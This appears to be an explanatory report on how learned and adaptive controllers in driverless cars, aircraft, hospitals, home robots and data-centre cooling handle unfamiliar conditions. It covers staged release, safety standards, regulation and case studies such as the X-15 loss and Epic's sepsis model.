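In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd becomes so cautious that it stops moving. Suppose two people stand 6 metres apart, 10 metres ahead of a robot, and each could walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s. A planner that avoids everywhere they could reach must treat the gap between them as closed after two seconds, but the robot needs nearly seven seconds to get there at the same speed. By then it would have to pass more than 10 metres to one side of them. After about seven seconds, the people could also have reached the place where the robot started, so even standing still breaks the planner's rule unless the designers make an exception for it.

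Better forecasts of each person separately don't fully solve this. Trautman and Krause argued that in a dense crowd there may be no gap until people react to the robot and make room. They proposed forecasting the movements of the robot and the people together, so the planner can count on some cooperation.

Rules for keeping a distance can cause the same problem when several apply at once. Parashar and colleagues learned from their drivers how far to stay from one parked vehicle, and warn that keeping that distance from several vehicles parked close together can turn the car into a "sitting duck". In work by Bouzidi and colleagues, the planner that had to satisfy four forecasts with one plan got stuck in a similar way.

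Branching helps when the car will soon learn what others intend, but it doesn't by itself account for people making room for the car. Planners based on game theory account for this by treating other drivers as decision-makers who respond to the car. According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, these planners are highly sensitive to errors in what they assume other drivers want. A car that moves forward because a pedestrian will probably step back is again relying on a forecast, which may be wrong if the pedestrian is looking at a phone and hasn't noticed the car.

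### When slowing down makes a network drive worse

Slowing down is the simplest precaution, but a learned controller may drive worse at a speed it wasn't trained at. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) of the University of Tartu tested this in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, using a one-tenth-scale car on a 17-metre track. They trained steering networks on laps of about 24 seconds (slow) or 15 seconds (fast), then ran each network at both speeds. Some networks used one camera image at a time and others used three consecutive images. The table shows how often the car crashed.

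| Network | Trained at | Crashes when driven slowly | Crashes when driven fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Slow speed | 0 | 10 |
| One image | Fast speed | 16 | 2 |
| Three images | Slow speed | 0 | 20 |
| Three images | Fast speed | 19 | 8 |

The 2023 paper reports these numbers as crashes in ten laps. *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift* (Roosild, 2022), the thesis that first reported the experiment, gives the same numbers for two trials of ten laps each, so the true rates may be half as high. The comparison between speeds is the same either way.

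The networks trained at the fast speed turned too early when driven slowly and hit the inside of the bend. A steering command takes time to have an effect, so a fast driver has to give it further from the bend. If the total delay in a full-size car is 0.3 seconds, the car covers 4.2 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 2.1 metres at 25 km/h. A network trained at the higher speed would turn about 2 metres too early at the lower one.

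For networks that use one image, the track looks much the same at any speed, but the correct output changes when the car drives slowly. This is concept shift, and a monitor that checks for unusual images would probably miss it. For networks that use three images, the input also changes, because successive images differ less at low speed. Tampuu and colleagues could partly distinguish the new speed from the old one by these networks' internal activity, with an AUROC of 0.83 for fast-trained networks and 0.91 for slow-trained ones.

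Tests on recordings barely revealed the danger. The one-image network trained on fast driving had only a 12% higher average steering error on recordings of slow driving, but on the track it crashed eight times as often. Roosild notes that teams commonly test full-size cars below the speed of the training data for safety, in one case at half the human driver's speed. The journal version, *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance* (Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste, 2024), warns that slower testing can lead engineers to misjudge how well a system drives.

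The experiment used small cars on one track, and the networks controlled only the steering. Tampuu and colleagues expect a smaller effect in systems that output a path for other software to follow, because the best path changes little at moderate speeds. Giving the network its speed as an input also helps, but only within the range of speeds in its training data. The teacher network that drove the car to collect the training data had learned from a range of speeds and could drive at both speeds.

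## Releasing in stages and deciding when to expand

Every test before full service leaves out something the cars will face later, such as normal speeds, passengers or a citywide power cut. Companies therefore release a controller in stages, removing one protection at a time, such as the employee at the wheel, once they have enough evidence from the previous stage.

### What each stage can reveal

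| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in scenarios that engineers have modelled, including very dangerous ones | Scenarios nobody has modelled, and errors in the simulator |
| Silent running | Where the software's plan differs from a human driver's | What would have happened if the software had driven |
| Safety driver | How the car copes with the results of its own actions | What would have followed each takeover |
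| Driverless, no passengers | Whether the car can stop, get help and recover with nobody on board | Passengers' behaviour |
| Limited service | Problems with pick-ups, drop-offs and ordinary demand | Other cities and seasons, and failures of a large fleet |
| Expansion | Rarer failures, and ones that affect many cars at once | Conditions the larger service has still not met |

Engineers can crash a simulated car thousands of times without hurting anyone, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose a car needs 27 metres to stop on a test track but 24 metres in the simulator. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of an obstacle, the real car would hit it in the same scenario.

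In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and plans a path while a human drives. Engineers look for places where the two disagree. For example, the human may pass a parked van at 12 m/s where the software would have driven at 10 m/s. Three seconds later, the car would have been 6 metres further back under the software's control, and the recording can't show whether a pedestrian or the driver behind would have acted differently. Silent running also doesn't reveal compounding errors, because the human keeps returning the car to familiar positions.

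When the software drives with a safety driver on board, its own actions determine what situations it meets next. But taking over cuts short the most informative events, and the Tempe crash showed that the safety driver's attention can lapse. Driverless testing without passengers is the first full test of the fallback, because nobody on board can move a stalled car. Other road users are still exposed to any hazard the software misses.

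A small fleet also can't show how a large one will behave, as Waymo found when its confirmation checks failed to scale during the San Francisco power cut. A company could test such checks in advance by sending its remote staff hundreds of simulated requests at once.

A company may have to return to an earlier stage. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car while California bars its driverless cars from them. Waymo told the magazine that its cars had driven on the state's freeways for years before it offered public rides there. Despite that experience, its cars later entered closed lanes.

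### Releasing to part of the fleet first

A company can also stage a software update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a new release makes a dangerous error every 200,000 miles. Engineers need to see three errors to recognise the pattern, and then they need another week to withdraw the release.

If every car gets the release at once, the fleet makes 20 errors a week. The engineers see the first three in about a day, and the cars make 20 more before the withdrawal, for a total of 23. If only 5% of the cars get it, they make one error a week. The engineers need three weeks to recognise the pattern, but the cars make only about four errors in total.

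A slow release can cause harm if the new software also fixes a dangerous error. Suppose the old software makes a different dangerous error once every 100,000 miles, and the new release removes it. Keeping 95% of the fleet on the old software for those four weeks then leads to about 152 errors that an immediate release would have prevented. The right speed depends on both how dangerous the old software is and how little engineers know about the new software. Waymo had this reason to send out its school-bus correction ahead of schedule.

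It also helps to change one thing at a time. If a company enters a new city and installs new software in the same week, and incidents then double, its engineers can't easily tell which change caused the increase.

### Learning from events in the field

Once cars are in service, a company improves them by repeating a loop: detect an event, restrict operation if necessary, find the cause, retrain, test the new version and release it.

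Crashes are easy to detect, but engineers need automatic triggers to find less obvious failures. These triggers can search the fleet's records for hard braking, long stops and requests for remote assistance. A car that drives past a stopped school bus may not set off any of them, so engineers have to write a trigger for that mistake or wait for a complaint.

The restriction should often come before anyone knows the cause. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers prepare an update strategy before deployment that defines how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the problem. A company can then close a road to its cars within hours instead of leaving them on it while it decides what to do.

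To find the cause, engineers replay the recording and change one part at a time. If the planner still drives into a closed lane when given the correct cone positions, the fault is probably in the planner. This is harder with an end-to-end system, which may have no separate list of objects to correct. In an October 2026 paper for a UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan mentioned how hard it is to see how such systems decide, reproduce their behaviour and trace the cause of an accident.

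Engineers then retrain the controller, but they need to hold back some recordings of the failure for testing. If they have 30, they can train on 20 and test on the other 10. Even if the new version passes all 10, its failure rate in such scenes could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Engineers also have to check for regressions, meaning situations that the old version handled and the new one fails. A total score can hide them. Suppose the old version passes 49,500 of 50,000 stored scenarios and the new one passes 49,600. That gain could consist of 250 repaired failures and 150 new ones. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions scenario by scenario and judge how common and how dangerous each new failure would be on the road. The library contains only situations somebody has recorded or invented, so the new version still needs a cautious release.

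### Controllers that learn while driving

In the field loop, the controller stays fixed between releases. Other controllers adapt during a trip by changing their internal numbers. AdaRIP, which gets a path from an expert when its networks disagree, is one example.

The main safety objection to letting cars adapt on the road is that nobody has tested the version now driving. If 1,000 cars adapt separately, after one day there are 1,000 different controllers, each with at most a day of evidence behind it. A car could learn a dangerous lesson from a lucky escape, such as that driving into deep water does no harm, or it could lose an ability it had that morning. After a crash, investigators would need a record of every change to reconstruct the controller that was driving.

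A fixed controller that handles a new road layout badly will keep doing so until the next release, even if every car meets that layout daily. Some limited adaptation is easier to justify because engineers can test the whole permitted range in advance. For example, a car can estimate the road's grip and adjust its following distance to match. A company can also let the software learn on board but keep any learned change from controlling the car until it passes the usual tests. A simplex switch could protect a car whose controller adapts freely, but only against hazards the engineers have modelled.

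### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Traditional vehicle-safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality," covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design or performance is inadequate for the situation. The Cruise crash fits this description, since the technical investigation found no hardware or software fault.

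Under the standard, engineers divide scenarios into four areas. The examples are illustrative.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing, for whom the car reliably stops | An odd costume nobody has tested, on a person for whom the car would brake anyway |
| **Hazardous** | A flooded fast road that the car may enter | Before October 2023, a pedestrian under a Cruise car that then pulls over |

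Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on how the car behaves in it, so retraining the controller can move a scenario from one row to the other even if nothing on the road changes.

Engineers first work on the known hazardous area. They look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a half-hidden traffic cone, that expose a weakness in the system. They then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set in advance.

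Validation is meant to shrink the unknown hazardous area. Engineers drive many miles on varied roads, generate unusual combinations in simulation, study past accidents and monitor the cars in service. Each hazardous scenario they discover moves into the known hazardous area, and a successful fix makes it harmless. Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) also helps, because it keeps the car away from both known and unknown hazards in the excluded conditions.

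Nobody can measure the unknown area directly, so companies need an indirect target. For example, if a company accepts at most one hazardous event of some kind per 10 million miles, then by the rule of three it needs about 30 million miles without one. The standard leaves the company to choose and justify that limit. If the hazards have a heavy tail, even that much testing may leave most of the area unknown.

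### Safety cases and performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as a principal author, covers the whole safety case. The case must address long lists of possible problems, from unusual road users to maintenance errors. An independent assessor checks whether the case is complete and well supported. The standard does not prescribe a particular technology, a set of road tests or a maximum crash rate.

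It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure during operation whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters, and its fleet has 2,000 encounters a week. If the claim is true and the errors are independent, the probability of three or more illegal passes in a week is about 0.1%. Three in a week would be strong evidence that the claim is false, even if no child has been hurt. The company should then restrict or repair its cars and correct the safety case.

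Indicators can measure harm, such as crashes, or warning signs, such as near misses. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the predicted time to a collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Neither would detect a car that passes a school bus while keeping a steady distance from everything else, so a company needs indicators tied to particular claims as well as general ones.

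ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to the AI components inside a road vehicle. Engineers who follow it translate a requirement for the whole car into requirements for a network and its data. If the car must obey a police officer at a dark junction, for example, they must specify how reliably the network detects hand signals, and what mixture of distances, lighting and partly hidden officers the data covers. They must then analyse the network's remaining errors, argue that the car can tolerate them, and keep checking after release. Like the other two standards, it does not set an acceptable error rate, so the company must justify its own.

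The Netherlands has proposed a related approach for the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators would check how a company manages its data, training and model changes, and would not have to reapprove the model after every update. This could get corrections into vehicles sooner. But a sound process can still produce a bad release, so the company would also need indicators it can use to detect one quickly.

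### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other text is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can build into their own law. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, because the objection period given in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027.

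Both texts rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in session notes reproduced in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation requires a manufacturer to define the ODD. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, not cause a collision by its driving, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical limits for these requirements. How well a car must handle something unfamiliar inside its ODD therefore depends largely on the safety case and the authority that reviews it.

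Under the fallback rule, a system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. A system designed to work without such a person must reach that condition by itself.

In papers from September and October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom raised two questions that remain open. They are how to assess the risk of a stopped state and what a vehicle must do after reaching one. The papers also suggested possible requirements for when expected remote support doesn't arrive, which is roughly what happened to Waymo's cars during the power cut.

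Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warns that without independent review they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants companies to report their mileage, and it wants incident reports to state whether the car was outside its ODD, whether it tried to reach a minimal risk condition and whether remote assistance was involved.

### US federal rules and California's permits

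The United States has no federal approval stage for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek a recall after the cars are on the road. As of early December 2026, no binding federal rule specifies how a driverless car must respond to unfamiliar conditions or what its fallback must be. The UN text does not change this automatically. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting the text, and must explain in writing if it can't.

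Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is developing federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA also plans to seek comment on repeatable tests of driving abilities. It is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance, roadworks and emergency workers, and will take comments until at least July 2027. Garner-Bunch's *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (2026) describes a clearer federal path from limited to broader deployment that includes lorries.

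Other federal proposals would reduce requirements. NHTSA has asked to renew its crash-reporting programme for three years in a streamlined form that it says concentrates on safety-critical information. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. A car without pedals may suit driverless service, but its owner can't easily put a safety driver back in it after a failure.

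California comes closer to a staged system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and public deployment, and the state's utilities commission separately authorises passenger services. To deploy, a company must identify the ODD and the conditions its cars can't handle reliably, such as snow or fog. It must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside the ODD. Finally, it must explain how they react if they leave the ODD or meet one of those conditions, which may mean handing over to a driver or reaching a minimal risk condition.

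Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has also let emergency officials send a company a message marking out an area. The company must, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. This can protect a fire crew from cars that don't recognise the scene, as long as the cars can still receive instructions and find a way out.

The DMV can also restrict a permit after incidents, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Paoletto reports that Waymo must now show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to freeways. Because such a test covers hazards that have already appeared, it gives less information about how the cars would handle unfamiliar ones.

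### The case for early release

Strict requirements can delay cars that would save lives. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly the cars improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

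Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that releasing autonomous vehicles early would save more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years. Over 30 years, it would save more in every combination of conditions the researchers examined, possibly hundreds of thousands. In some cases, waiting would lead to more than half a million additional deaths. In the cases most favorable to waiting, the death tolls would be comparable.

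A simplified version shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose human drivers would cause 33,000 deaths a year, and automated cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after release. Suppose also that the automated cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90% safer over 20 years. The lives saved in a given year are then 33,000 × their share of driving × their safety advantage. The table gives the 30-year totals, including for some less favourable cases. The figures are invented, not RAND's.

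| Policy | Safety at release | Safety after 20 years | Lives saved in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10% safer | 90% safer | 241,000 |
| Release now | 10% safer | 10% safer | 31,000 |
| Release now | 10% more dangerous | 90% safer | 232,000 |
| Release now | 10% more dangerous | 10% more dangerous | −31,000 |
| Wait 20 years | 90% safer | 90% safer | 33,000 |

Releasing automated cars early saves lives overall even if they turn out slightly more dangerous than human drivers at first, because they make up only a small share of traffic while they are at their worst. Most of the benefit comes later, when the cars have improved and many of them are on the road. If they never improve, early release saves few lives or causes many additional deaths.

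### Replies to the model

Critics can therefore question whether the cars will improve. Kalra and Groves's argument is strongest if cars learn faster on public roads than they could otherwise. Yet a company can gain much of this experience with a safety driver, and retraining can create new failures. A company may also close before the lessons from its fleet lead to a safer service, as Cruise did after its 2023 crash. However, supervised testing needs an employee in every car, and this expense limits how many rare events the cars can encounter.

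It is also hard to know whether a newly released car is 10% safer than a human driver, because deaths are so rare per mile. A regulator who adopted the 10% policy would have to rely on injuries, near misses and simulation, and might approve a car that is more dangerous than a human driver. Judging by the table, this mistake matters much less if someone can detect it and the cars then improve.

The risk can also rise for some people even when the average falls. Suppose that of every 100 people killed on the roads, 80 are in vehicles and 20 are on foot or on bicycles. If automated cars cut the first group to 64 and raise the second to 26, deaths fall by 10%, but pedestrians and cyclists are 30% more likely to die. They did not choose to ride in the new cars and may get little benefit from them. Supporters of early release can reply that delay also puts people at risk without their choosing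 it, because human drivers will kill some of them in the meantime. The model counts every death equally, so it can't be used to decide whether a company may impose a new danger on one group to protect another.

Part of this dispute is out of date for Waymo's city driving. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, more than the 75% reduction that one of RAND's stricter policies would require before release, although RAND counted deaths. That record doesn't cover snow, freeways or another company's software, where a regulator may still have to decide without good evidence of even a 10% advantage.

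## The same problem in aircraft, hospitals, robots and industrial plants

Engineers in other fields also have to decide how far to trust an automatic system in unfamiliar conditions. How hard this is depends largely on whether the system has a safe state to retreat to, how much time there is to decide, and who is likely to notice an error.

| Setting | Safe state | Time to decide | Who can notice an error |
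|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket plane re-entering the atmosphere | None until it lands | Seconds | The pilot and ground staff, if their instruments work |
| Sepsis alert on a hospital ward | Ordinary care without the alert | Minutes to hours | Nurses and doctors |
| Robot arm in a home | Usually holding still | Seconds, or longer once it has stopped | Anyone in the room |
| Data-centre cooling | Conventional control | Minutes | Plant operators and automatic checks |
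| Driverless car in traffic | Sometimes none | Often under a second | Often nobody in time |

### The loss of an X-15

On 15 November 1967, the American test pilot Michael Adams died when his X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up over California. It was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. The MH-96 used a fixed rule, not a trained network, to adjust its gains, the numbers that determine how strongly the controls respond to an error in the aircraft's motion. The accident is still relevant to learned controllers because the system changed its own behaviour in flight, and a long run of successful flights had not shown that it was safe.

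Control surfaces have little effect in thin air and a strong effect in dense air, so the right gain varies greatly during a flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15's MH-96 controller raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a set size. Engineers therefore didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance.

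In a simplified model, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *KE*, where *K* is the gain and *E* is the effectiveness of the control surfaces. With *K* = 10 and *E* = 0.1, one correction removes the error. If the aircraft descends and *E* rises to 0.25 while the gain stays at 10, the multiplier becomes −1.5. Each correction then makes the error larger, turning 1 degree into −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4 degrees.

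The real system didn't always lower its gain in time. Slack in the mechanical controls could delay the reduction, and a large command could hide the signal the system used to adjust itself. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment began to disturb the aircraft's systems. The equipment had not operated on a high-altitude flight before, and managers had not required environmental tests. Adams reported warning lights and later the loss of two dampers, but the flight controller kept telling him he was doing well. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, so nobody there saw it turning sideways. It entered a spin at about 230,000 feet (70 km).

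The aircraft came out of the spin into a steep, upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. NASA's *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (2023) explains that this oscillation prevented the system from reducing its pitch gain as the air pressure on the aircraft rose. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

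Investigators have disagreed about how responsible the pilot was. The original accident board thought that Adams had let the aircraft turn off course because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the electrical fault and the warnings ground staff had received. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the staff had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. Switching off the MH-96 when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

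The system's strengths may also have made errors harder to notice. NASA found that pilots generally didn't detect failures of its electronic components, partly because the gain adjustment compensated for them. The adjustment also hid the changes in handling that pilots normally use as cues about airspeed or landing gear.

By then, this X-15 had completed 64 flights without a fatal accident. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a fatal accident rate of up to about 5% per flight. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the Flight 3-65 accident the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive control system planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts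 from the X-15.

### Current practice for learned components in aircraft

Most aircraft have more time to recover than an X-15 in a dive. An airliner that loses all engine power at cruising height can still glide for more than 100 km, and a crew that doubts a landing aid can usually climb away and try again. Engineers can therefore often design a recovery manoeuvre that works whatever the learned component has done.

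The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to do this with runtime assurance, a form of the simplex architecture in which the complex controller may be a neural network. The network then needs less proof that it is safe, because safety depends on the switch and the recovery manoeuvre.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for the learned component. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that only supply information (level 0), assist people (level 1), act under human oversight (level 2), or operate with little or no human intervention (level 3). Applicants would have to state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, show that its data represent those conditions, and monitor it for changes in the data or falling performance. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough if that person can't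 realistically notice and correct an error.

Most of this is still a proposal. EASA published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they prepare for levels 1 and 2 and cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. The agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also opened separate draft guidance on reinforcement learning and level 3 for comment until 12 August 2026. The rules are therefore least developed for the learned systems with the least human supervision.

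### Late alerts and unnecessary treatment in hospitals

Hospital prediction models usually advise a person rather than act, but they involve a similar trade-off between alerting late and alerting needlessly. For sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, a late alert delays treatment, while a false one can lead to antibiotics the patient doesn't need. In a 2017 study of 49,331 patients in New York State, Christopher Seymour and colleagues found that the odds of death were about 4% higher for each hour's delay in completing the first set of treatments. Also in 2017, Pranita Tamma and colleagues found that a fifth of unnecessary antibiotic courses in one hospital led to a side effect.

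The best-known test of such a model, now mainly of historical interest, was published in 2021. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues independently evaluated a sepsis model that Epic, a maker of medical-records software, had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, missing 1,709 cases. About seven in eight of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

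These alerts were better than chance but changed the probability of sepsis very little. About 6.6% of all stays involved sepsis, compared with 12% of the flagged stays and 5.4% of the others. So if a doctor would examine any patient with at least a 2% risk, or give antibiotics only at a 30% risk, the alert should not affect either decision. It helps only when the minimum risk that would justify an action lies between 5.4% and 12%. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. The company later revised the model and recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

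The timing of the alerts was also a problem. In 2024, Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested the model only on predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It did little better than chance. A model can score well by using the tests and drugs that doctors have already ordered, but its alerts may then be correct and still come too late to help. Similarly, a driving network can learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on.

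Conditions can also change after launch. A study of 24 American hospitals found that Epic's sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 and continued with ordinary care.

Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues found better results with a different system in a 2022 study across five hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate among sepsis patients was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors confirmed an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study wasn't randomised, so some of the difference may reflect which patients doctors attended to first.

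Hospitals can look for such problems with a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about current patients but staff don't see them. In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues in Toronto described a silent trial of a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants from ultrasound images. Its AUROC had been 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets. The trial revealed a severe failure without affecting anyone's treatment, but it could not show how doctors would respond to the predictions.

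Once staff act on alerts, the model becomes harder to evaluate. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, 30 of them would have developed sepsis, and early treatment prevents 20 of those cases. The records then show only 10 correct alerts. Retraining on these records could teach the model that the patients it helped had been safe. The US Food and Drug Administration's December 2024 guidance lets manufacturers get advance approval for specified changes to a model, along with the tests each change must pass. In September 2025, the agency asked for comments on how to measure AI medical devices' performance in everyday use.

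### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Every home differs from the laboratory where a robot learned its tasks. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that uses the background to identify objects. If the pans in its training images were usually in kitchens, it may fail to recognise a pan on a sofa.

Training in many homes can greatly reduce this problem. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls wheeled robots with two arms. The robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the model's training data. Performance improved with the number of training locations, and with about 100 of them the model did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This is good evidence that new rooms need not remain a major obstacle, although the tasks were of familiar kinds and the company tested its own product.

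Results are worse when the camera position, objects and tasks also vary. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of π0-FAST-DROID, an earlier model from the same company, without retraining it for their laboratory. On average, it got about 42% of the way through a task. LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark published the same year by Senyu Fei and colleagues, changes one feature of familiar tasks at a time. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

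A robot at home can often recover from a failure by trying again. In 2024, Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues reported an average success rate of 90% in unfamiliar environments for five simple skills, such as opening drawers and picking up paper bags. Their system checked the result with a vision-language model and retried if necessary. If each attempt succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 91%. But a robot that misjudges how a drawer opens will probably fail in the same way each time, and retrying cannot undo some failures, such as a broken glass.

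Holding still isn't always safe either. A robot arm may be holding a pan over a flame, and a two-legged humanoid needs working balance control to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on someone.

### Data-centre cooling

Data-centre cooling has a usable fallback and plenty of time. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions will affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from those that meet the safety limits.

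The chosen action is first checked against limits that the operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the learned controller violates a safety limit, or an operator switches it off, the plant can return smoothly to conventional rules. DeepMind also restricted the controller to a narrow operating range at first, giving up some energy savings, and planned to widen the range later.

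Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a similar algorithm worked in two commercial facilities. An ensemble of networks predicts the value of each quantity that has a limit, such as a water temperature. The controller permits an action only if

*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* is the disagreement among the networks, *α* sets the amount of caution, and *u* is the limit. Suppose the limit is 12 °C and *α* is 2. A setting with a predicted temperature of 11 °C and a disagreement of 0.3 passes, because the sum is 11.6. A setting with a prediction of 10.5 °C and a disagreement of 0.9 fails, because the sum is 12.3.

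This margin protects the plant only if the networks' predictions differ when the networks lack data. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the historical data showed little about the effect of changing them. Luo and colleagues found that a model could predict these data well without using the settings at all. So they changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predicted effect matched what cooling engineers expected.

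The controller also sometimes chose an action partly because the networks gave different predictions of its energy use, so that it could learn from the result. It explored this way only among actions predicted to stay within the limits. Daily retraining helped it adapt to changes in equipment and weather, although sensors could drift and then jump when someone recalibrated them.

In three-month trials at two sites, the learned and conventional controllers ran the cooling on alternate days. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and met the limits about as often as the conventional one. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that the engineers had set too tightly. The savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

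This is stronger evidence than Google's figures, which compare the controller with the data centres' past performance. On that measure, the improvement rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted an earlier claim of 40% for the recommendation system as lacking peer review and reproducibility.

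Other companies have since used learned cooling control. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use in the company's data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* cites savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre in 2025. But Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may not predict savings elsewhere, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind development of the algorithms. Energy savings are also weak evidence of how a controller would respond to a rare equipment failure.

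For new systems, *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a silent period followed by supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. A company releasing cars in stages can't isolate the risk as fully, because even one test car shares the road with other people.

### What carries over to road vehicles

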